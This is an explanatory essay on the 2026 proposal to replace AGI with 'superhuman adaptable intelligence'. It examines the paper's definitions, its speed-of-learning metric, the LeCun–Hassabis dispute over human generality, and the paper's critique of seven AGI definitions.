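# Superhuman adaptable intelligence: judging AI by how fast it learns important new tasks

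## What superhuman adaptable intelligence is

Superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) is a proposed goal for artificial intelligence research. An SAI system could quickly learn tasks new to it and then do them better than people. Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv proposed the goal in a preprint, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, on 27 February 2026. They want it to replace artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal that OpenAI and other large AI companies have set. AGI usually means an AI that matches people across most mental or paid work, but it has no agreed definition, which is one of the complaints in the paper.

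The four come from Columbia University, New York University and the startup Distyl, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. LeCun, the best known of them, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, led AI research at Meta for years and then founded a startup, AMI Labs. He disliked the term AGI before the paper. Turing Post recounts that in a 2024 talk at Columbia he said he preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", a phrase that Meta took up, so SAI is at least his second substitute. He explained his objection in an interview, *AI for the Real World*, saying that the mark of intelligence is the ability to "solve new problems you've not been trained to solve".

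### An unfamiliar instrument

Suppose a chemistry laboratory gets a new type of spectrometer. The manual gives little detail, and nobody has written about the machine online yet. The laboratory wants an AI system to run it, which means choosing settings, taking readings and noticing when a reading is bad. AI researchers call this a task, meaning a piece of work with a goal and some way of telling success from failure. A skill is the ability to do such a task reliably. The system lacks the skill on Monday but may have it by Thursday. The SAI proposal is about how quickly it learns.

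The system already has some knowledge when it starts work on Monday. Most AI systems today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Software runs the network on examples, or lets it try things out, and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce its errors. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained mostly to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. A language model in charge of the new spectrometer would therefore start with a good deal of knowledge from optics textbooks and the manuals of many older instruments. Whatever a system knows or assumes before it meets a task, whether its designers built it in or it learned it earlier, is called its prior. Two systems that each take two days to learn the spectrometer have not learned equally well if one of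 them already knew a nearly identical instrument.

Researchers usually compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. An ordinary benchmark for the laboratory would use samples with known contents, and the score would be the share of readings the system got right. This score would not show whether the system had learned the skill that morning or already had it from training.

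A specialist is a system built or trained for one kind of task, such as handling spectra. A generalist is meant for many kinds, so the same model might run a spectrometer, draft a grant application and fix the laboratory's website. Goldfeder and colleagues use "specialist" in this task-based sense, but usage varies somewhat. In a 2026 position paper at ICML, a large machine learning conference, Homanga Bharadhwaj argues for "specialists" in home assistance, meaning models fitted closely to one person and their surroundings, however many chores they do.

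### Two definitions that do not match

The paper defines SAI twice. In the abstract, a system counts as SAI if it "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also fill in where people have no ability. The formal definition, in the fifth section, describes SAI as "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and able to adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility".

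The paper's abstract applies the requirement that a task be worth doing only to tasks humans can do, while the formal definition applies it only to tasks they can't. For example, people can solve crosswords while hanging upside down, but this skill hardly matters. Under the abstract, a system that could never learn to do this well could still count as SAI. Under the formal definition, the system must be able to learn to do it better than people. The paper includes the utility clause to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks, but the clause doesn't exclude the many useless tasks that people can do.

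The paper's closing discussion uses another phrasing, "important tasks inside and outside the human domain", which limits both kinds of task to important ones. This version is the most sensible and probably the intended one, although it omits the requirement that the system surpass people.

None of the versions defines what makes a task important. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates but leave the choice to others, since in their view it mostly doesn't affect their argument. That seems right for the argument against AGI, but it is more of a problem for a goal that is supposed to guide research. Anyone who wants to test a system for SAI has to pick some tasks, and a list based on market value will differ from one based on a vote. High-frequency trading might make only the first list, while running a spectrometer would probably make both.

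The definition also doesn't specify how much a system must be able to do at once. It concerns what the system could learn, and the authors explicitly do not require mastery of the whole human domain. The spectrometer system therefore need not know how to tune a piano, as long as it could learn to. The wording leaves open whether the system must still be able to run the spectrometer afterwards, and whether one system must do both jobs or two copies that diverged after Monday could each do one. The authors lean towards separate specialists, which engineers would combine when a job needs several.

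### Speed, and what else the measure needs

SAI "is measured by the speed" with which an agent, meaning a system that acts, acquires new skills and learns new tasks. The argument for measuring speed instead of counting skills is that possible skills are endless, so any checklist covers only a small fraction of them, and testing them one by one is "a Sisyphean endeavor". Speed of learning also stays informative when the tasks change.

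For the spectrometer, speed can be measured as the time between delivery and dependable results, but learning also uses up other resources, such as samples. If one system takes an hour and ruins four hundred samples, while another takes two days and ruins six, a laboratory with few samples would want the slower one. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this in their discussion, where the central quantity becomes "speed and efficiency" in acquiring skills "under realistic resource constraints". They would judge advances by how reliably and how quickly they produce new competence. They give no formula and do not say how to weigh speed, efficiency and reliability against one another.

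Measuring how fast a system learns also requires a target level of performance, since a system may reach a beginner's level in minutes and never reach an expert's. The definition's target is to do better than people. This is in tension with the authors' objection to François Chollet, whose 2019 definition of intelligence they consider closest to their own, for wanting to benchmark progress against human intelligence in particular. They accept that human performance can be a useful reference point early on, but argue that fixing on it limits evaluation to human tasks and constraints. They may be right, and tasks that no person can do have no human level to use. But showing that a system exceeds humans at a task still requires knowing how well humans do it.

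The metric also leaves out the range of tasks a system can learn. A program that mastered every new spectrometer within a minute but could learn nothing else would have an excellent speed of learning and still be far from SAI, because the definition covers everything people can do (or everything important). A usable score would have to combine speeds over many different tasks and weight each one, which brings back the question of importance that the paper sets aside.

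Besides time and materials, adaptability can be measured by how much manual setup a new task requires. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (May 2026), a book-length proposal that treats adaptivity as a stage on the way to AGI rather than a replacement for it, counts the settings a person has to choose by hand before a system can take on a new task. By this measure, a system that needs five settings is more adaptive than one that needs fifty. The book acknowledges that the count is crude and that designers can game it by burying their choices in constants fixed during training. Still, the count includes human work that learning time leaves out. If the spectrometer system learned the instrument in an afternoon because an engineer had spent a month configuring it, reporting only the afternoon would overstate its adaptability.

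### The argument in five steps

Goldfeder and colleagues call for adopting SAI in the fifth of their numbered positions. Their reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Human intelligence is specialized. Evolution fitted people to a narrow range of problems, and they feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. (Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, rejects this and calls brains "extremely general".)
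2. The current definitions of AGI fail, because each of them is unattainable, inconsistent, impossible to measure or not really about generality.
3. Generality over all possible tasks is a myth in practical terms. A system that must be ready for any environment cannot count on regularities that a more restricted system can exploit.
4. AI research should therefore embrace specialization. The authors' leading example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and was built for that purpose.
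5. SAI should be the guiding goal of the field, with speed of learning as its measure.

The steps of the argument depend on each other less than their numbering suggests. Even if people are as narrow, and every definition of AGI as muddled, as the authors believe, it might still be best to build one broad system that does many things well. The case for specialists needs separate evidence about how performance changes when a single system takes on many tasks.

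The step from specialization to SAI is also less direct than it looks, because a system able to learn any task that people can do is, in the ordinary sense, extremely general. The proposal reconciles the two by having the system start with generic knowledge and then specialize in whatever the situation requires, so its capacity to learn is broad even though the result is narrow. This is coherent, and it fits the proposed techniques, self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data) and world models (which predict how a situation will change). But it means that someone can accept speed of learning as a goal while doubting that specialists will outperform generalists, or the other way round.

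### Doing against learning

The paper compares SAI with rival definitions on a map with two axes. As The Decoder describes it, one axis runs from performance ("do"), meaning what a system can already accomplish, to adaptability ("learn"), meaning what it could learn to accomplish. The other axis is the scope of tasks, which narrows from any task at all, to tasks humans do, to the human tasks that matter economically.

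The everyday idea of AGI, an AI that can do everything a human can do, is at the "do" end of the first axis, and its scope is human tasks. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by what it can do, but over a narrower range of tasks, describing it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Chollet's definition is at the "learn" end because he equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills, and his preference for human benchmarks keeps its scope close to human tasks. SAI is also at the "learn" end, but its scope is harder to place on a single line because it excludes human tasks that do not matter (at least in the abstract's version) and includes useful tasks that no human can perform.

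If the manufacturer had trained a system on a laboratory's new spectrometer before shipping it, the system would pass any "do" test on its first morning there, but that wouldn't show how well it would cope with the next instrument.

### Reception

The proposal joined an existing discussion. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul, Leif Hancox-Li and colleagues had already written a position paper titled *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Mariame Tighanimine, who co-wrote that paper, also wrote *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* with Lê-Nguyên Hoang. It reviews the pitfalls of generality and stresses the industrial value of specialized systems. Goldfeder and colleagues add a replacement goal and a measure for it.

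Direct replies have been few and short. The paper's discussion page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, had no comments at the end of July 2026. Bill Benzon agreed with the paper in a blog post, *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026). He expects work on AGI to continue alongside a growing number of specialized systems like AlphaFold, which he prefers to think of as instruments.

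Eric Siegel, a machine learning consultant and former Columbia professor, also objects to the name. He published his reply first in Forbes and then in Machine Learning Times, as *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. He considers the paper a "net positive" and thinks "adaptable" is the best word in the acronym because it ties projects to something measurable. But he thinks "superhuman" and "intelligence" keep alive the hype that the paper was meant to escape. He points out that such words help raise money; LeCun's startup had just raised a billion dollars. Siegel reads the proposal as a return to narrow AI, one task at a time. That reading fits the hybrid, problem-by-problem approach he has long recommended to companies, but it is narrower than the paper's definition, which requires a system that could learn any of the tasks.

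The sharpest disagreement came from Natnael Getahun, in a blog post of 8 March, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Immediate Thoughts* (2026). Getahun grants that human intelligence is specific and that AGI lacks a good definition, but rejects the case for specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues had compared AI systems to organisms and firms, which do worse in one niche when they adapt to another. Getahun answers that an organism cannot easily change its environment, whereas developers can change an AI system's architecture, its cost and the computing power it runs on. Getahun also argues that building specialists one at a time would take too long to cover what people want from AI. Researchers should instead make general systems cheaper and more accurate, and reduce the harm that training on one task can do to another. Getahun gives no data to support these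 arguments, but does ask a fair question about the paper's slogan that the AI for folding proteins should not be the AI for folding laundry, which is why one system should not do both if it is cheap and very good at each.

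## Is human intelligence general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* first argues that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". Two common views oppose this. Some people think an educated adult is general because she can already do a wide range of things, from planning a journey to threading a needle. Others think people are general because they can specialize in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues consider these views circular because both define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the model of it.

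Their own argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world.
2. People do badly at many well-defined tasks outside that range, and cannot learn to do them well.
3. People do not notice most of what they cannot do, so they seem general to themselves.
4. Human intelligence is therefore specialized. People adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.

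The third premise matters least, because the conclusion could be true even if everyone knew their own weaknesses. The premise only explains why people would feel general if they weren't. People do know many of their weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists very limited working memory, slow reading and arithmetic, and how quickly people lose skills and forget facts.

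LeCun has a more radical version, about things people cannot conceive of. He used a container of gas as an example in *Yann LeCun*, an AI Podcast interview from some years ago. Physicists describe the gas with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and treat the unknown motions of individual molecules as heat. LeCun suggested that those motions might have a strong structure that humans are "just not wired to perceive". Nobody can rule this out, but it is hard to see what would count as evidence for it, since anyone who described such a structure would have conceived of it.

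### Walking, echolocation and chess

The first premise rests on Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking feel effortless because they evolved over millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. LeCun still argues this way. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) quotes him saying that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no domestic robots.

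The paradox is good evidence that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is. It is weaker evidence about which tasks people can learn, because an ability that evolved for one purpose can serve others. People can do calculus as well as walk, though evolution can hardly have selected anyone for calculus. They also now understand a fair amount of cosmology, which counts against a similar argument that the psychologist Steven Pinker is sympathetic to. In The Conversation's summary, the argument is that human ancestors did not need to understand the wider cosmos to spread their genes, so natural selection would not have favored the brainpower to do so.

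Echolocation, locating objects by their echoes, is the paper's example of something that animals do and humans cannot do "at a high level". Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, taught it to blind and sighted people aged 21 to 79 in 20 sessions over ten weeks. Both groups improved considerably on every measure, and in some cases they performed about as well as expert echolocators. Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight blind experts who had used mouth clicks daily for more than three years. They could detect a shift of 3 centimetres in an object half a metre away.

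Bats echolocate well enough to catch flying insects, so the words "at a high level" probably save the claim. Still, ten weeks is a short time to learn a skill that most people never use, and this looks more like wide adaptability than a limit. The paper's defense could be that human hearing evolved and echolocation only reuses it. But then almost any task that people learn will fall within "the range of tasks that we evolved to address", since people must learn it with some evolved ability. That would make the conclusion true by definition, which is the fault the paper finds in its opponents' position.

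The main example supporting the second premise is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is good at chess only by comparison with other people. The best programs beat him easily, and writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer very difficult. LeCun attributes this to the limits of human memory. A program can examine each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, two moves by each side produce some 1.5 million sequences, far more than a person can keep in mind.

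Carlsen's losses show that people play chess poorly compared with machines. But whether people are general depends on how many kinds of task they can learn, and they can learn chess well enough to beat a beginner every time. The paper also says that strong chess is easy "by any objective metric" but names no metric. Strong chess is easy for a modern computer running methods that programmers developed over decades. LeCun notes that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and that it took longer.

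### The dispute of December 2025

LeCun had made the same case two months before the paper. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized, and that our belief that we are general is "simply an illusion".

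Demis Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined with a formula in 2007, is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models approximate such systems. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

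Elon Musk then posted "Demis is right", as Benzinga reported in *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is highly inefficient at most computational problems.

Hassabis's technical argument rests on Turing completeness. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and a system that can do the same is Turing complete. A person with unlimited paper and time could follow any program by hand, so it is plausible that brains are Turing complete. But that isn't enough to show that human intelligence is general, because carrying out a program is different from learning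 a task. A clerk could work out the shape of a protein by doing AlphaFold's arithmetic for longer than recorded history, but someone else would have had to supply the method. Nobody would call a 1980s home computer extremely general, though it would also be Turing complete if it had unlimited memory.

His point about inventing chess is better because it bears directly on the second premise. Designing an airliner like the 747 is far from anything hunter-gatherers did. But thousands of people designed the 747, drawing on centuries of written science, so the example is better evidence of what humanity can learn than of what one person can.

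The February paper replies that Turing completeness is irrelevant. It says that brains being Turing complete is "far from an obvious fact", which is more guarded than LeCun's concession in December. Even if brains are Turing complete, the paper argues, people work with finite memory, time and attention, and so handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

### Counting the possible tasks

The word "sliver" is based on a calculation. A simple task might be to look at some inputs, each of them on or off, and answer yes or no. With one input there are four possible rules: always say yes, always say no, say yes when the input is on, or say yes when it is off. Mathematicians call such a rule a Boolean function. With n inputs there are 2^n combinations of on and off, and a rule can answer yes or no to each combination independently, so there are 2^(2^n) rules. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations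 and therefore 2^1024 rules, or about 1.8 × 10^308, compared with around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun applied this to the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. He said that if each fibre is either active or inactive, there are 2^1,000,000 possible functions, and the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them. But 2^1,000,000 is the number of possible input patterns. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), which makes his point much stronger.

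A brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. A system that stores B bits can be in at most 2^B different states, so it can represent at most 2^B different functions. Suppose a brain stores 10^15 bits. Fifty inputs have about 1.13 × 10^15 combinations, so the possible functions of those inputs outnumber the brain's states by a factor of more than 2^(10^14).

Time is an even tighter limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits per second, although the senses gather at least a billion. An arbitrary function of 34 yes-or-no inputs is a table of about 17 billion yes-or-no answers. Writing out the table at 10 bits per second, sixteen hours a day, would take about 82 years.

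However, the same argument applies to every physical system. A data centre that stored 10^20 bits, a hundred thousand times as much as the imagined brain, would fall short at 67 inputs instead of 50. By this measure, a future SAI would also be specialized, to nearly the same degree as a person. The argument therefore doesn't show that humans lack a kind of generality that a machine could have.

It also has little bearing on real-world tasks, because nearly all of the functions it counts have no pattern. Suppose someone has seen the right answers for 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations of ten on/off inputs. About 16.8 million functions fit those answers, and for each remaining combination, exactly half of them give yes. If all of these functions are equally likely, no person or machine can do better than guess. By contrast, a person might work out the rule "say yes if at least six inputs are on"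 from a few dozen examples. Useful tasks tend to have regularities like this, so people lose very little by being unable to learn functions without a pattern.

So the counting argument also needs the claim that some of the functions beyond human ability have structure and matter. LeCun tries to support this with a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other children, because the visual cortex mostly connects cells that receive neighbouring points of the image. If he is right, human vision depends on a built-in assumption about space. But nobody has run the experiment, and natural scenes don't arrive scrambled.

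Protein folding is a better example. Amino acid chains fold in a highly regular way that matters a great deal to medicine, yet people cannot predict the shape from the sequence as AlphaFold can. This supports the second premise more directly than any count of functions. To find out how many useful tasks people cannot do, researchers would have to examine actual tasks like this one.

### Three meanings of "general"

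LeCun was mostly right that the quarrel is about words. At least three meanings are in play.

- Universal: able to do well at all computable tasks, within real limits of time and memory.
- General in principle: able to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data.
- General in practice: able to learn many tasks that are unlike one another, in the time people actually have.

Goldfeder and colleagues establish that humans are not universal, but no finite system could be, and Hassabis never said humans were. He claims that people are general in principle. His Turing-machine argument makes this plausible for carrying out computations but leaves it open for learning. Goldfeder and colleagues also deny this claim, but their reply about finite resources doesn't refute it, because the claim is about what people could do with unlimited resources.

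Generality in practice is closest to what most people mean by "general", and the two sides hardly disagree on the facts about it. Hassabis cites science and airliners as evidence of human generality. The paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence also describes people as able to do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, which makes it a matter of degree. They stress that people are limited, since almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, but they add that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also argue that there is no neutral way to weight all the possible goals and environments, so there is no single scale of generality and no threshold for counting as general.

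The case against AGI holds that an AI modelled on human abilities would not deserve the word "general". To support this, the paper has to show that people lack generality in practice, but its evidence mostly shows that they are not universal. Hassabis's reply also has a problem, because it relies on Turing machines when his goal does not. According to Kahn, he defined AGI at Davos a month later as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and he could have defended that goal without mentioning Turing machines.

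### Whether tools count

The paper compares Carlsen without a computer to a computer, but people can do much more with tools. A chemist with a spectrometer can measure invisible infrared light, and a schoolchild with a laptop can beat Carlsen at chess. If tools count as part of human ability, the second premise loses most of its examples, and few useful tasks remain outside the human domain. But excluding tools would also exclude much of what people ordinarily can do, including long division on paper.

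Language itself may be a tool. Wolpert (2022) calls it perhaps the most important "cognitive prosthesis" humanity has developed. He also thinks it is "horribly limited", and asks whether this deeply limits mathematics, which people formulate in language. On his view, people could have blind spots even with all their tools.

A reasonable compromise is to ask who supplies the method. The schoolchild who copies moves from a chess program has not learned chess, while the programmers who wrote it did find a way to play better than any person. All of the programmers' tools should count when we judge what people can get done, but when we judge what one mind can learn, they should count only as far as they leave the learning to the person. The definition of SAI does not specify whether a system must exceed people working alone or people using the best software they have. The second standard is much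 harder to meet, and it rises whenever people get better software.

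## Definitions of AGI and the three tests the authors apply

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* judges current definitions of AGI in light of its claim that humans are specialized. It sets three tests for any goal meant to guide research.

1. The goal must be feasible, meaning possible in theory. Being hard to build does not count against it.
2. It must be internally consistent. A definition that claims to be general "must actually be general in a meaningful way".
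3. It must be assessable. It should point to subgoals and strategies, and there must be a clear metric for progress.

Few definitions of AGI could pass both of the first two tests. A definition that covers every possible task fails the first because no finite system could do all of them well, while one that covers fewer tasks fails the second because the authors do not regard it as general. To pass both, a definition would have to cover less than every possible task and still be general "in a meaningful way", and the paper does not say what that scope would be.

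### Seven quotations

The paper applies the tests to seven quotations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any machine. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wanted to measure how well a system learns skills rather than which skills it already has. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed testing AI systems on the mental abilities that psychologists test in people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, in *Position*, ranked systems on levels from "emerging" to "superhuman". The remaining quotations come from Demis Hassabis and from OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles.

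| Source, as the paper credits it | Words under test | Verdict | The paper's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general, and the goal is too narrow |
| Morris and colleagues | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not consistent | It covers only tasks with economic worth |
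| Hassabis | "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks and omits physical ones |
| Chollet | "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" | Not consistent | Chollet grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues | "broad generality" and "high performance" | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot produce such a system |
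| Legg and Hutter | "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | Not feasible | Their range includes every computable environment |
| OpenAI | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not assessable | Testers would face an ever-growing set of tasks |

The Charter's sentence is in the table twice and fails a different test each time. Both verdicts could be right, since according to a note on the table, some definitions fail for several reasons and only one is given. But crediting the sentence to Morris and colleagues is a mistake. They quote it as OpenAI's in a review of nine earlier definitions, and they criticize it. They point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value, and that legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system from doing valuable work.

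They also see economic value as a possible yardstick, which counts against the verdict "not assessable". The Charter's definition requires only *most* valuable work, so a tester could estimate whether a system meets this bar from a random sample of paid tasks, much as a pollster estimates a vote.

The other quotation credited to Morris and colleagues does not appear in the body of the latest version of their paper, and it leaves out two important parts of their view. They say their "Competent AGI" level best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. That level requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, which is demanding but not impossible in theory. They also require the ability to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. Goldfeder and colleagues' criticism that Morris and colleagues focus on "direct performance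 over adaptation" is therefore unfair.

The paper quotes Legg and Hutter accurately, but its claim that they emphasize ability over adaptability is doubtful. A few pages after the quoted sentence, Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability "to adapt and learn as quickly as possible" within the limits of the problem. That is very close to the metric for SAI.

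Their measure also gives every agent a score. AIXI, a theoretical perfect agent, gets the highest. The feasibility test shows that nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could run it, but researchers can still try to build agents that score higher than current ones.

The paper gives two arguments for infeasibility. The first is the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The second is that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This assumes that every task gets an equal share. A system could instead spend half its energy on the first task, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, so that every task gets some energy, though the later ones get very little. The theorem also gives all problems equal weight. Legg and Hutter's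 measure gives simple environments much more weight than complex ones, so neither argument applies directly to it.

The paper also quotes them as calling human intelligence "far too limited", but they used those words to describe the view that a machine is intelligent when it resembles a person. Elsewhere they do suspect that people might not score very high on their measure compared with some learning algorithms, so the paper could have supported its point with that passage.

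A third quotation, about the "various practical challenges" of building a test, is correct. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called it "not straightforward". But Legg and Hutter had argued that a definition does not have to be a practical test. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, yet mathematicians do not define randomness as passing those checks, because someone could then construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of a concept, but researchers pursuing a goal also need to know whether they are getting closer to it. An approximate test might be enough for that.

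The remaining quotations are sound. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the sentence in the table. The full quotation from Chollet combines a remark from his introduction with a definition that comes more than twenty pages later, without changing the meaning of either. The paper takes Hassabis's words from a 2024 article in *Science* by Melanie Mitchell, and they are consistent with what he said at Davos in 2026.

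### A complaint about one word

Four of the seven verdicts are "not consistent", and all four depend on what "general" means. If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their goal "human-level AI", it would be consistent. Their goal also does well on the other two tests. It is feasible, since well-educated adults already meet it, and assessable, since it comes with ten abilities to test and an overall score.

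The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson said that human-level systems should be able to do the tasks people get paid for, and the paper puts this definition in the same inconsistent category. According to a footnote, he never used the term AGI, but the paper includes him because he thought of humans as "more-or-less" general purpose.

"General" usually applies within an understood range. A general practitioner, for example, treats many kinds of illness but isn't expected to work outside medicine. In Chollet's phrase "human-like general intelligence", "human-like" specifies the range, so the phrase is not the contradiction in terms that the paper calls it.

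Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about semantics, and answer that semantics are "extremely important" when defining the end goal of an entire field. They warn that a wrong idea of generality can hide how a general intelligence could be built. It can also make the goal too narrow, as when people define AGI as imitating humans. Chollet would agree that definitions matter, since he ranks goal definitions and benchmarks among the strongest drivers of scientific progress.

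Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers some evidence for the second danger. It starts from a taxonomy of human cognition that an AGI system should be able to match, so a system would presumably get little credit for abilities that people lack. But this comes from using people as the standard, which the word "general" doesn't require. Morris and colleagues also use the word, and they suggest that systems at their highest level might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals.

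So the charge of inconsistency is mostly about wording. The paper's other objection is that human-centred goals leave out useful things no human can do. This is a better objection because it would still apply if everyone stopped saying "general".

### The same tests applied to SAI

The authors say that SAI "sidesteps issues of feasibility" because it requires a system to adapt to tasks instead of already being able to do them. This is partly right. Nearly any infant can learn any of the world's several thousand languages, but nobody speaks them all. Being able to learn any task in a set is easier than being able to do them all at once, because a learner can use all its memory and practice time on one task.

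This advantage mostly disappears if developers can copy the learner. If a system can learn any human task in a reasonable time, developers can train one copy for each task, and together the copies will do everything Hassabis asks for. A performance-based definition is therefore much harder to satisfy than SAI only if it requires a single model to have all the skills at once.

In other ways SAI demands more than the definitions it is meant to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match one well-educated adult, and they deliberately leave out physical skills. The formal definition of SAI requires a system to exceed humans at any task they can do, including physical tasks, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. Taken literally, the requirement to exceed humans at every task is impossible to meet. Two careful adults always draw at noughts and crosses, and no machine can do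 better against perfect play. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would solve this problem.

The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to SAI, because it covers learning and search methods. If it rules out a system that does well at everything computable, it also rules out one that learns everything computable equally well. SAI avoids this problem by limiting the tasks to those that people can do or would find useful. The definitions from Hassabis, OpenAI, and Hendrycks and colleagues also limit the tasks, and the paper criticizes them for it. SAI's limited scope does more to make it feasible than its emphasis on learning does.

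SAI passes the consistency test as written simply because it makes no claim to be general. Chollet could pass just as easily by calling his quantity "skill-acquisition efficiency" and never mentioning general intelligence. It is harder to reconcile "any task humans can do" with a call to embrace specialization. The two are consistent if one broad learner becomes a different specialist for each job, but Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that any one system could match human adaptability, and they favour a hierarchy of diverse models. Someone or something then has to choose, train and connect those models for each new task. If engineers do this, their working time has to count as learning time, whereas a hierarchy that does it by itself is a generalist with specialized parts.

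The authors expect SAI to do best on the third test, because testers can measure speed of learning without going through an endless list of skills. But testers must still choose which tasks the system learns, and the paper failed the Charter because of this same problem. Morris and colleagues agree that nobody can list every task, and they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. Such a benchmark would also work for measuring speed of learning.

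An advantage of measuring speed is that developers cannot train a system in advance on a task nobody has invented yet, so testing it on a few new tasks can show a lot about how it learns. A disadvantage is that the definition of SAI sets no deadline, so no result could ever prove that a system is not SAI. A system that cannot drive today fails a driving test today, but one that has not learned to drive after a month of practice might still learn in the second month. Legg and Hutter noticed the related problem that, given enough time, a system can solve a hard problem with little intelligence by trying a vast number of possible solutions.

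A time limit for each task would make SAI testable, but also harder to achieve. For example, learning to outperform surgeons within a week is much harder than learning to do so eventually.

### Others who made learning the goal

The idea of defining intelligence by the ability to learn is older than AI. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions of intelligence from psychologists includes "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and "the capacity to acquire capacity". Morris and colleagues report that Murray Shanahan's 2015 book *The Technological Singularity* described AGI as a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A definition of AGI can therefore also make learning the goal. SAI adds a higher standard of performance and tasks outside the human range.

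Goldfeder and colleagues consider Chollet's definition the closest to SAI, but they reject his human benchmarks and object to calling such a definition general. A third difference seems more important, which is that SAI's metric, speed, doesn't account for a system's prior knowledge or amount of training. Chollet wants any measure to account for both, because developers can otherwise raise a system's skill as much as they like by adding more of either.

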